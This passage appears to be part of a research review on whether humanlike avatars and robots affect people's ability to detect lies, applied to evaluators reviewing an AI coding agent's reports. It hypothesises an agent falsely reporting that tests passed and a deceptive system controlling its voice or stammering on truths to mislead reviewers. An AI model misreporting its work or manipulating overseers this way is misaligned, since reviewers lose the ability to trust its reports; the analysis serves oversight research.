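If manner mostly adds noise, people might do better by ignoring it. Verschuere and colleagues tested a simple rule in which people judge only how detailed a statement is. In the final version, the judge rates detail from 0 to 10 and calls the statement true if it scores 6 or more. The reasoning is that someone who lived through an event can describe more of it, while a liar has to invent details and may avoid them because others could check them.

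In one of nine experiments, 192 people read transcripts of interviews about an errand that only the honest speakers had carried out. Trained coders had found that the honest transcripts contained more detail, by 0.96 standard deviations. Readers who judged honesty however they liked rated lies and truths almost identically (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations), while those who rated only detail gave the truths clearly higher scores (0.75). In another experiment, four interviewers used only detail to judge 44 people they had just questioned. They correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, or 79% overall.

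The readers failed even though they had a strong cue and were free to use it, which fits poorly with Hartwig and Bond's conclusion. At least with statements like these, people seem to weigh cues badly as well as having too few good ones.

The evidence that people must ignore every other cue is weaker. Verschuere and colleagues found that people who judged by detail alone were more accurate than people who rated four cues including detail (66.4% against 59.1%). Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 participants. People who judged by detail alone, with the cut-off at 6, scored 67%, but the four-cue group scored 64.2%. Without the cut-off, people who judged by detail did slightly worse than the four-cue group. Most of the benefit may therefore come from drawing people's attention to detail and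 telling them how to use it.

All these statements described recent events that honest speakers could recount at length, and the liars had been told to lie. Liars who knew the rule could add detail to their stories. Software can produce invented detail very easily, so the rule's success with human speakers does not show that it would work on statements by an AI.

### When eye contact goes with lying

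Lob and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether the rule of judging only by detail protects people from misleading behaviour. In the first, which compared text with ordinary video, people who used the rule were right 60.9% of the time, and people who judged freely were right 52.6% of the time. About 42% of the viewers told to use the rule mentioned nonverbal cues when asked how they had decided, so the instruction did not stop all of them from noticing the speaker's manner.

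For the second experiment, Lob and colleagues selected two sets of recordings. In the misleading set, honest speakers looked away from the interviewer 80% of the time and liars only 29%. In the neutral set, both looked away about 55% of the time. Each of 88 students watched four truths and four lies from one set. The third experiment repeated this with 143 students and added a group who had to judge only by gaze, calling people who looked away liars.

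| Experiment | Basis for judging | Correct with neutral gaze | Correct with misleading gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Detail only | 83.5% | 59.5% |
| | Anything | 57.1% | 56.8% |
| Third | Detail only | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| | Anything | about 58% | 39.4% |
| | Gaze only | 52.2% | 19.0% |

Lob and colleagues report only the group's overall average and the score for misleading videos, so the figure of about 58% is calculated from those two numbers.

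In the second experiment, the researchers expected the rule to protect people, but the students who used it lost 24 points with the misleading videos, while those who judged freely lost almost nothing. One possible explanation is that people cannot ignore a shifty or steady gaze even when told to, and that the gaze affects how detailed a story seems.

The recordings suggest a simpler explanation, because truths and lies differed less in detail in the misleading set than in the neutral one. The original interviewers had given the neutral truths an average of 7.0 for detail and the neutral lies 3.0, while the misleading truths averaged 6.5 and the misleading lies 4.5. The gap also shrank by about half in a software count of details and in a count of checkable details. The interviewers' scores for the four misleading lies were so spread out that at least one must have reached 6, the point at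 which the rule calls a statement true. None of the neutral lies did. Students who judged detail as the interviewers did would therefore have made more mistakes with the misleading set even without seeing the speakers. This could explain much of the rule's loss in both experiments, and Lob and colleagues' evidence for a loss in the third is weak.

The smaller gap in detail cannot so easily explain the results of students who judged freely in the third experiment. Truths in the misleading set were still more detailed than lies, so a weaker detail cue should have moved these students towards 50%, not down to 39.4%. To score that far below chance, they must have used a cue that misled them, as in the third row of the lens-model example, and gaze is the obvious candidate. Another quality of the eight speakers, such as likeability, could have contributed. The effect was also inconsistent, since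 students who judged freely in the second experiment scored 56.8% with misleading gaze. Averaged over both experiments, misleading gaze lowered these students' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

The rule still helped in the third experiment, where students who used it on the misleading videos beat those who judged freely by nearly 29 points. Students who judged only by gaze got 19% right, which shows how badly that method can fail when speakers' eyes don't behave as the judges expect.

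### Speakers whose manner is designed

Lob and colleagues had to search through recordings to find liars with a steady gaze, but a developer can program an avatar to have one. A person's eyes and voice could in principle reveal something about a lie, because the person telling it also controls them, or fails to. An avatar's gaze and tone come from software that need not have any information about whether the statement is true. The coding agent's avatar could say "The test passed" with the same calm assurance whether the test passed, failed or never ran. Developers are also likely to prefer faces that look pleasant and competent. People who look this way tend to be believed, but these qualities have almost no validity as signs of honesty, even in people.

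A manner unrelated to truthfulness does not by itself make lies harder to tell from truths. If an avatar delivers every report in the same manner, its demeanour can't help a reviewer separate true reports from false ones, but it adds no noise either. A manner that seemed sincere would make the reviewer more inclined to believe every report (a higher c) without changing how well they could tell true reports from false ones (d′). Manner adds noise when it varies for reasons unrelated to truth, for example if the software adds gestures at random, or if a reviewer compares several systems with different faces.

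A reviewer would do worse than chance only if the system delivered false reports more convincingly than true ones. A malicious developer could design it to do so. This might also happen unintentionally, if developers trained a system on users' approval and it became most reassuring when its work was poor. A developer could instead make the voice more hesitant when the system is less certain, which would help reviewers notice some honest mistakes. But this would offer little protection against a deceptive system that could control its own voice.

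These possibilities matter only if people read an avatar's gaze and tone roughly as they read a person's. Lob and colleagues suggest using avatars or actors in future experiments so that researchers could change a speaker's gaze while keeping the words, the face and the amount of detail the same.

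## Robots and virtual characters programmed to look dishonest

An artificial face shows signs of lying only if someone programs it to, so researchers can choose exactly when each sign appears. They have used a talking head, a virtual dice player and two humanoid robots to test whether people read such signs on a machine as they would on a person.

### A dice player that leaks

In *Catch Me If You Can* (2005), Matthias Rehm and Elisabeth André of the University of Augsburg reported two studies of characters that lie. In one, a talking head lied while presenting films, and in the other, an animated character played dice against people. The characters' faces showed faint signs that an emotion was fake, such as a smile that did not fully hide another feeling. Rehm and André wanted to know whether these signs would put users off or make the characters seem more human.

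Rehm and André (2005) explain in *From Chatterbots to Natural Interaction* that nobody can win the dice game without lying and catching the lies of others. Two people sit at a table with the character projected onto a screen at the end of it. Each player in turn rolls two dice under a cup, looks at them privately and announces a result, which must be higher than the one the previous player announced. The higher digit comes first, so a five and a two make 52. Doubles beat all ordinary rolls, and 21 beats everything. The next player either believes the announcement and rolls, or challenges it and sees the dice.

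In *She is just stupid*, Rehm (2008) writes that he gave the character facial signs of lying so that it would not always have a perfect poker face. He took them from Ekman, who described four ways a lying expression may differ from a sincere one. The real emotion may flash across the face for a fraction of a second or show through a false smile, and the false expression may last too long or be stronger on one side. Rehm used two of these signs, combining smiles with traces of disgust, sadness, anger or fear, in different strengths and with different degrees of asymmetry, to make 32 expressions. In some, the mouth smiled normally while the eyebrows frowned.

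*Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) reports that users could tell virtual characters' genuine smiles from fake ones, some without being aware of it. Users also rated the character that did not deceive as more reliable, trustworthy, convincing and credible.

Neither result shows that people caught more lies. Players may find everything a shifty-looking character says less credible, which would lower c and leave d′ unchanged. d′ would rise only if the shifty look increased their doubt more in rounds when the character lied than in rounds when it told the truth.

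The rules also let players catch lies without looking at anyone's face. After an announcement of 61, the next player must claim at least 62. Two dice produce 62 or better 44% of the time, so that player has to lie the other 56% of the time. After an announcement of 65, the next player has to lie 78% of the time. Someone who challenged every high claim would therefore catch many of the character's lies. To measure the face's effect, researchers would have to compare the same announcement with and without a suspicious smile.

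### False smiles on a robot

*Simulating Deceptive Cues of Joy in Humanoid Robots* (Endrass, Haering and colleagues, 2014) tested similar signs on a physical robot face. The robot, Alice, had a silicone face with motors inside that moved it. The motors were too slow or too noisy for Ekman's brief flashes of real emotion, so the researchers used only smiles that were lopsided, did not involve the eyes, or covered another emotion. In an online survey, 96 people watched videos of seven smiles and rated how happy Alice seemed on a seven-point scale. The table compares the six fake smiles with the genuine one, which involved both the mouth and the eyes.

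| Fake smile | What the face did | Significantly less happy than the genuine smile? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth only | Eye region did not move | No |
| Lopsided, weak | One corner of the mouth rose barely, the other clearly | Yes |
| Lopsided, uneven | One corner rose barely, the other strongly | Yes |
| Lopsided, strong | One corner rose clearly, the other strongly | No |
| Over anger | Mouth smiled, eye region looked angry | No |
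| Over surprise | Mouth smiled, eye region looked surprised | No |

Endrass and colleagues had expected all six smiles to look less happy. Only the two in which one corner of the mouth hardly moved did. They suggest that people paid more attention to the robot's mouth than to its eyes, which would explain why an angry brow made no difference. Viewers may have just seen a smaller smile, without sensing anything false about it.

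The survey also asked only about happiness. Alice said nothing that could be true or false, and a person can look unhappy while telling the truth. The study is most useful as a warning to designers that people may overlook a sign that looks obvious in a diagram of the facial muscles.

### Predicting a stranger's generosity

Researchers at Northeastern University, MIT and Cornell University made a better case for letting people see whom they are dealing with. They thought earlier studies had failed to find reliable signs of trustworthiness because those studies looked for a single gesture, when the signal was more likely to be several gestures that occur together in a live conversation.

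They began with 86 students in 43 pairs of strangers. Each pair talked for five minutes, either across a table or by instant messaging without emoticons. The students then played a game for money in separate rooms. Each student had four tokens and could keep them for $1 each or give them to the partner, who got $2 for each. If both students gave everything, each earned $8. If one kept everything and the other gave everything, the first earned $12 and the second earned nothing. The students also predicted how many tokens their partners would give.

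Students who had met face to face predicted about 37% more accurately than those who had typed. Both groups gave similar numbers of tokens, so meeting in person did not make people more generous.

The researchers then counted 12 kinds of gesture in recordings of the face-to-face conversations. Touching the hands, touching the face, crossing the arms and leaning away together predicted meanness, though none was a significant predictor by itself. Students who made more of these gestures gave fewer tokens and received fewer from their partners. In lens model terms, the gestures were somewhat valid cues to meanness, and partners used them in the right direction.

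This is a serious argument in favour of embodiment. Most lie-detection experiments use short recordings of strangers, so viewers cannot ask questions or watch the person react to them. A live conversation may reveal information that a typed chat does not. If an avatar's movements depended on an AI system's real dispositions in the same way, an evaluator who read only its text would miss evidence.

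But the evidence for the 37% improvement is thin. The researchers report a p-value of .05, and their test statistic, F(1, 41) = 3.99, corresponds to about .052, on the edge of the usual threshold. The students who met in person could also hear each other, and they probably exchanged many more words in five minutes than students who had to type, so the advantage may have come from the voice or the words.

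The measure of accuracy also has a weakness. It is the average gap between the number of tokens a student predicted and the number the partner gave, and it mixes up two abilities, much as percent correct does. If most people give three tokens, someone who predicts three for every partner will usually be close, even if they can't tell a generous partner from a mean one. Meeting in person might have given students a better idea of how generous people are in general, and that alone would have reduced their errors.

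The choice of gestures calls for even more caution because the researchers made it after looking at the data. They chose four gestures from 12, which can be done in 495 ways. They were guided partly by earlier research on friendly and unfriendly behaviour, but they also required the set to predict giving at the 5% level. The reported p-value of .03 is therefore not an independent test of the set, and the researchers describe this stage as exploratory. The relationship was also weak, since four extra gestures, one of each kind, went with only about 0.15 fewer tokens.

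The experiment's most important limit as evidence about lie detection is that the students had nothing to lie about. To rule out strategic deception, the researchers told the pairs nothing about the game until after they had talked, so a student who was going to keep all four tokens did not yet know it and had no reason to hide anything. Someone who intends to deceive has a reason to sit still and lean forward. The experiment suggests that people can sometimes judge a stranger's general disposition, which is a different task from judging whether a particular statement is true.

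### Nexi

The researchers next tested whether the four gestures cause distrust or merely accompany something else that does. They needed a partner who could make these gestures on demand without making others by accident. People cannot control their bodies that precisely, so the team used Nexi, a humanoid robot with a movable face, neck, arms and hands.

Each of 64 people from the Boston area talked with Nexi for ten minutes. This was a Wizard of Oz study, in which hidden people control a machine that participants believe acts by itself. A woman in another room spoke for Nexi from a script, and software copied her head movements to the robot. A second operator moved its arms and torso. With 31 participants, Nexi made each of the four gestures between one and three times. With the other 33, it made ordinary conversational gestures instead, and moved about as much overall. The woman voicing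 Nexi did not know which gestures each participant saw. Afterwards, the participants played the token game, believing that Nexi was their partner.

The four gestures lowered people's trust in Nexi by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale but did not affect how much people liked it, so they did not just make a bad impression in general. People who trusted Nexi less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer, and the gestures had no significant effect on tokens except through trust. Multiplying the estimates for each step gives about 0.13 fewer tokens expected and 0.14 fewer given, out of four. The effect on giving would be slightly larger, but still small, if low expectations also made people less generous.

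The researchers regard this as confirmation of the signal they had found in people, but it confirms only that people respond to the gestures. The evidence that the gestures predict how someone will behave still comes from the 42 students whose gestures the researchers counted. The robot experiment could not test that prediction, because Nexi had no intention to share or keep its tokens and the researchers decided at random which participants would see the gestures. Participants therefore used the gestures even though they carried no information about what Nexi would do.

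The same result therefore supports a worry about embodiment, because participants treated the robot's movements as evidence about its character although it had none. A developer could exploit this just by leaving out crossed arms and touches to the face, which would make a robot seem more trustworthy whatever it went on to do.

*Computationally modeling interpersonal trust* (2013), a follow-up by the same research group, describes a computer model that used trust-related gestures to predict how much a person trusted a new partner. The model predicted this more accurately than people could. It relied on what the group had learned from the earlier experiments, so it is not an independent replication. It also predicted trust, and people can trust a partner who is deceiving them. A more informative replication would specify the four gestures in advance, give some partners a reason to deceive,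 and compare video calls with voice calls so that both groups could talk at the same speed.

### Building leakage on purpose

Poggi and colleagues designed a virtual character whose expressions, unlike Nexi's gestures, depend on an internal state. Their program records the emotion the character is supposed to have and separately chooses the one it should display, for example to be polite to a customer. The program divides the face into eight areas and uses rules to decide which emotion appears in each. If the character is disappointed but should look happy, the mouth smiles while the inner ends of the eyebrows stay raised, as they do in sadness. The muscles around the eyes, which tighten in a sincere smile, do not move.

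Poggi and colleagues wanted people to notice the difference. A polite smile and a happy smile mean different things, so a character that can produce both can communicate more. Because the program works out the false smile from the recorded emotion, the raised eyebrows are by design a valid sign of a mismatch, but only between two emotions in the program. An avatar could say "The test passed" with a consistently happy face and still be wrong about the test.

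Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboLeaks*, propose going further by having a robot show signs of discomfort when it lies. Such signs, known as leakage, are involuntary in people, so a programmed version can only look involuntary. The researchers argue that leakage would make a robot seem more human and also more honest about its lies. For instance, a care robot that told a patient a comforting white lie would also subtly signal that it was lying. The paper presents a planned experiment and predictions but no results.

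The plan uses Mastermind, a game in which a student tries to work out a hidden row of four coloured pegs. After each guess, the robot will put out small pegs that show truthfully how close the guess was. For two groups of students, it will also praise the guess, whether or not the guess deserves it. One group will hear this praise in a calm voice from a robot that keeps steady eye contact. For the other, the robot will widen its eyes as if afraid and blink 50% more often. It will also raise its pitch by 10 to 15 hertz on some words, repeat itself, pause for up to half a second and say "uh" or "well". A third group will get only accurate, neutral feedback.

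Esposito and colleagues predict that students will trust the nervous robot more than the calm liar, but less than the accurate robot. The Augsburg ratings give some reason to doubt this, since users there preferred the character that did not deceive. The comparison is inexact, because both robots that give praise in the new experiment will be deceiving the student. If the prediction is right, it may be bad news for an evaluator, because the stammer might increase trust by making the robot seem human. The warning sign would then have made a liar more persuasive.

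The experiment could not show whether leakage helps people detect lies. The researchers measure trust, engagement and how human and transparent the robot seems, but they do not ask students which praise was false. The robot also never gives sincere praise, so the researchers could not calculate d′. They could fix both problems by having the robot praise good guesses too, and asking students after each compliment whether they believed it. They would still have to allow for the small pegs, because an attentive student can use them to work out how good a guess was without looking at the robot's face.

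The design's two aims, encouraging the student with false praise and signaling that the praise is false, also conflict. False praise encourages only a student who believes it, so it stops working if the student notices the stammer and understands it. If the student doesn't notice the stammer, it has given no warning. Esposito and colleagues hope that a signal can work below the level of awareness, so that the user is informed and the lie still has its effect, but it is hard to see in what sense the user would then be informed. An evaluator, at least, needs a warning they can act on.

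### Who controls the sign

How much such a sign would help people detect a deceptive AI depends on how often it appears with lies and how often with truths. Suppose again that 5% of a coding agent's 1,000 reports are lies, and that its avatar sometimes stammers. The table shows three invented cases.

| When the avatar stammers | Lies with a stammer | Truths with a stammer | Share of stammered reports that are lies | Share of calm reports that are lies |
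|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly during lies | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| At random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Only during truths | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5.2% |

If the avatar stammers mostly during lies, a reviewer who relied on stammering alone would detect lies far better than Bond and DePaulo's average judge, with a d′ of about 2.5 compared with 0.20. If it stammers at random, the sign is useless. If it stammers only during truths, a reviewer who opened the log only after a stammer would check 47 or 48 honest reports and miss all 50 lies, and would probably feel safer than a reviewer who had never heard that stammering was a sign of lying.

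A deceptive system that controls its own voice can move from the top row to the bottom one. In an experiment based on the Joker Game, some human players similarly displayed stereotypical signs of lying on purpose, as part of a more sophisticated deception. But people have to work to keep their voices steady, and often fail, whereas software can produce a steady voice as easily as a shaky one. The system could also stammer through a true statement to make the reviewer reject it.

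A system could do this without planning to. If reviewers gave a lower rating to every report delivered with a stammer, training on those ratings would teach the system to stop stammering, either by lying less or by lying in a calm voice.

The designs described so far avoid the problem because someone other than the liar knows the truth. In the Mastermind game, the experimenters choose the hidden code, and the program can identify false praise by checking each guess against it. An agent that writes its own reports has no such check unless a separate program compares each report with the log. That program could make the avatar stammer when the two conflict, and the agent couldn't prevent it. The stammer would then be as reliable as the program's check. But people overlooked most of the false smiles on Alice's face, and a program that found a failed test in the log could instead display a written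 warning that named the test.

Leakage in the original sense would be a sign that nobody designed and that the system could not suppress. A speech model that generates words and tone together might conceivably sound different when it lies, for reasons its developers do not know. None of these experiments could have detected such a sign, because in each a person chose what the face, voice or body would do.

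## Whether a more human appearance makes falsehoods more believable

One worry is that people will believe an AI system more readily simply because it looks human. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, list excessive trust among the risks of humanlike design. They also distinguish human likeness, which designers give to a machine, from anthropomorphism, which happens in users' minds. A designer can therefore add a human face without making people see the machine as any more human.

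Most experiments on humanlike appearance have measured only how often people believe falsehoods or follow bad advice, so they cannot distinguish greater credulity (a higher c) from a poorer ability to tell truth from falsehood (a lower d′).

### Belief in a robot's false statements

In the closest experiment, *Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024), a robot taught ten short lessons to 22 pupils aged 14 or 15, in groups of two to four, at a middle school in Hakodate, Japan. The robot, Furhat, is a head with an animated face projected onto a translucent mask, so the researchers could change the face without changing the machine. Eleven pupils saw a human face and the other eleven saw an anime face. The robot spoke with a human voice, and a hidden operator turned its head so that it seemed to look at the pupils.

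Eight of the lessons were deceptive. In one, the robot taught that Suriname is a cold country where people eat penguins for dinner. In others, it advertised a trip to the site of an invented battle with bears, asked the pupils to elect it administrator of the moon, and explained how the people of Nagoya had acquired a "super sugarcane gene". The two truthful lessons were a motivational speech and a description of Monaco. After the lessons, pupils answered yes or no when asked whether the robot was telling the truth and whether they had believed it completely.

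Pupils who saw the human face said more often than those who saw the anime face that they had believed the robot completely (p = .01), and Salem and Sumi conclude that an anime face gives some protection against deception. But the two groups did not differ reliably in whether they thought the robot was telling the truth, or in complete belief for any of the four kinds of deception taken singly, though the difference for one kind came close (p = .06).

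The p-value of .01 comes from adding up the answers about every lesson except the motivational speech. Eleven pupils answering about nine lessons would give 99 answers for each face. Salem and Sumi count 110, apparently because they doubled the answers about Monaco to match the other categories, which had two lessons each. The larger problem is that answers from the same pupil are not independent, since a pupil who trusts robots will tend to do so in lesson after lesson. Suppose that any two answers from the same pupil have a correlation of 0.2. The 110 answers would then contain only as much information as

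110 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 39

independent ones. If the original test treated all 110 as independent, allowing for this would raise the p-value from .01 to about .12. Any correlation above 0.08 would be enough to take it past .05. Pupils who heard the lessons together may also have influenced each other, which would weaken the result further.

Even a reliable difference in the total would not show that the human face made pupils worse at telling truth from falsehood, because the total includes the true lesson about Monaco and would also rise if pupils believed everything more. Estimating d′ for each face requires knowing how often pupils believed true lessons, and the researchers have only 11 answers per face, all about a single lesson on a country new to the pupils.

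It is also unclear whether human likeness caused the difference. Pupils did not rate the human face as significantly more humanlike than the anime one. Salem and Sumi noticed afterwards that the human face was more expressive, because its mouth opened wider when it spoke. The pupils' written comments do support the researchers' view, since many who saw the anime face expressed doubts and only one who saw the human face did. But the study used only one face of each kind, so any other difference between the two could be responsible.

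*Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, relied less on what people say they believe. In two experiments, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement with misleading information in it. They were told that a robot had prepared the statement, and the robot looked human, mechanical or like a mix of the two. Psychologists have long used this method with human witnesses, because people often remember the misleading details as part of what they saw.

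The robot's appearance made no difference to how misled people were, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it. This held for the blended robot, although robots that look almost human can make people uneasy and mistrustful, an effect known as the uncanny valley. People may dislike or distrust a robot and still absorb what it tells them. However, the experiments concern memory, so they are more relevant to Levine's truth default than to an evaluator's deliberate judgment of honesty.

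### Following unreliable advice

Researchers can also measure belief by seeing whether people act on what a machine tells them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone warfare in which a robot gave random advice. The advice was unreliable but not deceptive, and the robot warned people that it could make mistakes.

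In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The first experiment compared a life-sized humanoid robot in the room (66 people) with a projection of a similar robot on a screen (69 people). When the robot disagreed, people changed their answers 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after it. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference.

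Wider research on physical presence is consistent with this. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, pooled 34 studies that compared robots in the room with robots on a screen or in virtual reality, and found no significant difference in how humanlike, socially present or engaging the robots were. The results varied between studies, so presence may still matter for some tasks. Holbrook and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to follow a robot's odd suggestions, such as throwing books in the trash, when the robot was in the room.

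In the second experiment, 423 people did the same task online with one of three virtual machines. The table shows how people rated each machine's human likeness on a five-point scale and how often they changed their answers when the machine disagreed with them.

| Machine | How it gave advice | Rated human likeness | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Speech, facial expressions and gestures | 2.61 | 67.9% |
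| Machine with a camera | The same speech | 2.54 | 68.9% |
| The same machine with a camera | Text box, with no reaction to people's choices | 2.30 | 65.1% |

Holbrook and colleagues report that people trusted the humanoid modestly more than the machine that used a text box. But the humanoid's face and body seem to have added nothing, since the talking machine without them changed slightly more people's minds. The humanoid and the talking machine both spoke and reacted to people's choices, which may explain why people rated them about equally humanlike.

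Even this modest effect is uncertain. The significant result is an interaction, so it depends on how people responded to agreement as well as to disagreement. After disagreement alone, the humanoid's advantage over the text box was 2.8 percentage points. That gap could easily be due to chance, because with roughly 850 disagreements for each machine the standard error is about 2.3 points, and it would probably be larger after allowing for repeated answers from the same person.

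People who kept their answers when the humanoid disagreed did lose more confidence in them, 10.6% compared with 7.1% for the machine with the text box. A reviewer who rejects a humanlike system's report may likewise feel less sure of the decision, and that could matter over hundreds of reports.

In both experiments, people's ratings of the machine's intelligence predicted whether they deferred to it. They rated all three machines in the second experiment as highly intelligent. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, cites a similar finding from a general knowledge task, where seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious did. According to the paper, there is limited direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more open to such changes.

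Participants in the drone experiments were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The main analysis did not test whether this ability differed between the machines, which an evaluator would need to know.

### Telling good advice from bad

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls accepting an AI system's wrong answers overreliance and rejecting its right ones underreliance. An experiment that measures both can show whether a human appearance affects people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures both for advice from panels of three AI advisers. Participants in an online study in Japanese made 50 predictions about people's incomes, whether offenders would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a dating partner again. They answered before and after seeing the advice.

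For 88 of the participants, the advisers had photographs of human faces, human names and a conversational tone. The researchers compared them with 89 people from an earlier study who had seen plain advisers. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the panel's majority. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, rejecting right advice counts as a false alarm, and d′ is calculated from the average percentages.

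| Task | Advisers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Plain | 65% | 38% | 0.08 |
| | Humanlike | 64% | 43% | 0.18 |
| Reoffending | Plain | 43% | 68% | 0.29 |
| | Humanlike | 46% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Dating | Plain | 48% | 58% | 0.15 |
| | Humanlike | 55% | 56% | 0.28 |

The researchers found no significant differences in how people used the advice. If anything, people with humanlike advisers were slightly better at telling right advice from wrong in all three tasks. On average across the tasks, they ended up with the correct answer 3.7 percentage points more often after an initial disagreement. The 95% interval runs from about 1 point worse to 8 points better, so any harmful effect is probably small.

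That interval assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, but the researchers recruited them for separate studies and did not randomly assign people between them. The wrong advice also came from predictive models' errors, whereas a deceptive system could choose which falsehoods to tell and make them hard to check. The advisers' faces were shown only as photographs beside written text, so the experiment provides little evidence about a face that moves and talks.

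*Perceptions of Agent Loyalty with Ancillary Users* (Reig, Carter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University that comes closer to deception. In a task like an escape room, 48 people had 20 minutes to search an office for seven hidden symbols that spelled a password. An assistant that seemed to belong to the office's absent owner gave them seven hints. Two of the hints led to decoys for half the participants, and five did for the other half. The rest led to symbols.

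The assistant was either a small robot that turned its head, a stationary tablet showing the same face, or a voice from a pair of speakers. An experimenter secretly controlled all three. The face was only a pair of expressive eyes, so the experiment tested the effect of having a face or body more than the effect of looking human. The assistant's form had no significant effect on trust, but each combination of form and hint quality had only eight people, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

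Reig and colleagues also asked people what they thought the assistant's goal was. Many said it was trying to help or hinder them. These answers matched the kind of hints the assistant mostly gave in 12 of 16 cases for the robot, 11 of 15 for the tablet and 4 of 12 for the voice. People therefore seem to have judged the assistant's purpose better when it had a face, as the robot and tablet did (p ≈ .03 for those two together against the voice).

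This result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the comparison was not planned in advance. The counts also include one person twice and omit people who mentioned neither helping nor hindering. But people's answers to another question suggest how a face might help them detect deception. They were more inclined to think that the voice had made mistakes than that the robot had (5.3 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale). Reig and colleagues suspect this was because the voice seemed less aware of its surroundings. If people blame a machine's false statements on ignorance, they may not consider that it could be misleading them on purpose, and a face might make that possibility easier to imagine.

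A more direct test would be fairly easy to run. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment in which people took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that mixed correct answers with plausible false ones. The experimenters measured both sensitivity and response bias, but they varied the chatbot's politeness rather than its appearance. Giving the same answers with and without a human face would show whether appearance affects how well people spot errors. To study deception, researchers would also need false answers that the system had some reason to give.

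### Faces on chatbots and ratings of trust

Most research on humanlike chatbots is about how much people trust them. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), Reani, He and Bao had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, had a human name (David) or a code, and wrote in a conversational or machine-like style.

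Human wording raised ratings of how humanlike the adviser seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photograph raised them by 0.20 points. This difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that wording matters more. The name made almost no difference to the ratings. None of the three cues had a significant direct effect on trust.

People who found the adviser more humanlike did trust it more. Reani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that design affects trust by changing how human the adviser seems. But people who like chatbots may simply give them higher ratings on everything. The experiment could not easily settle the question, because the cues changed people's perceptions so little. Trust in the adviser's competence was about 0.21 points higher for each extra point of perceived human likeness. Even if human likeness caused that whole difference,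 the photograph would raise trust by only

0.20 × 0.21 ≈ 0.04 points,

which is less than the standard error of the comparison, about 0.05 points. The researchers also did not vary whether the advice was good, so the experiment cannot show whether a photograph makes bad advice more persuasive.

A photograph lacks the movement and speech of a realistic avatar, and experiments on talking avatars that use large language models are still scarce. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar of this kind. Of the avatar's features, the text of its answers at the bottom of the screen contributed most to trust, possibly because the sound was not always clear. Captions also let a reviewer read an avatar's report as well as watch its face, which might limit any distraction.

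Some evidence suggests that realism makes a virtual speaker more credible. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the uncanny valley, describes an experiment in which a virtual character presented an argument. Listeners found the character most credible when it had a realistic face and a human voice, and less credible when it had a realistic face and an artificial voice. The experiment measured how convincing the character was but did not test whether people could tell its true claims from false ones.

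In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between human likeness and trust. The correlation was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots. In two meta-analyses of social robots, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that humanlike cues had small effects overall, but changing a robot's face or movements could have medium to large effects on trust and on the sense that the robot was socially present. Moving faces may therefore have more influence than the still photographs in the chatbot experiments.

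Trust includes several judgments, however, and not all of them concern honesty. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 Reddit users to rate an AI assistant's ability, its integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles) and its benevolence (whether it has the user's interests at heart). People who saw the assistant as more humanlike also tended to see it as more benevolent. Once the researchers allowed for how intelligent people thought it was, human likeness had no reliable link with ability or with integrity, which is the closest of the three to honesty. The researchers did not vary the assistant's appearance, so these are only correlations.

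According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), people may like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. Where a human appearance does increase trust, it most likely makes evaluators less willing to call a statement deceptive (a higher c) without changing how well they tell lies from truths (d′), as in the replication effort on general trust and lie detection.

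The table compares the main experiments on appearance.

| Study | What varied | Sample | Outcome | Did it measure discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and Sumi | Human or anime face on a robot | 22 pupils | Belief in mostly false lessons | No, only one factual lesson was true |
| *Do not fear your robot overlords* | Human, mechanical or blended robot | Two experiments | Effect of misleading statements on memory | No |
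| Holbrook and colleagues | Robot in the room or on a screen; humanoid or plain machine | 135 and 423 | Changing answers after random advice | Not compared between machines |
| Reig and colleagues | Robot, tablet face or voice alone | 48 | Trust, and beliefs about the assistant's goal | Only indirectly, through guesses about its goal |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Photographs, names and conversational tone | 88, and 89 from an earlier study | Use of right and wrong advice | Yes, for errors but not for lies |
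| Reani and colleagues | Photograph, name and wording | 1,256 | Perceived human likeness, trust and risk | No |

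## What a humanlike voice adds

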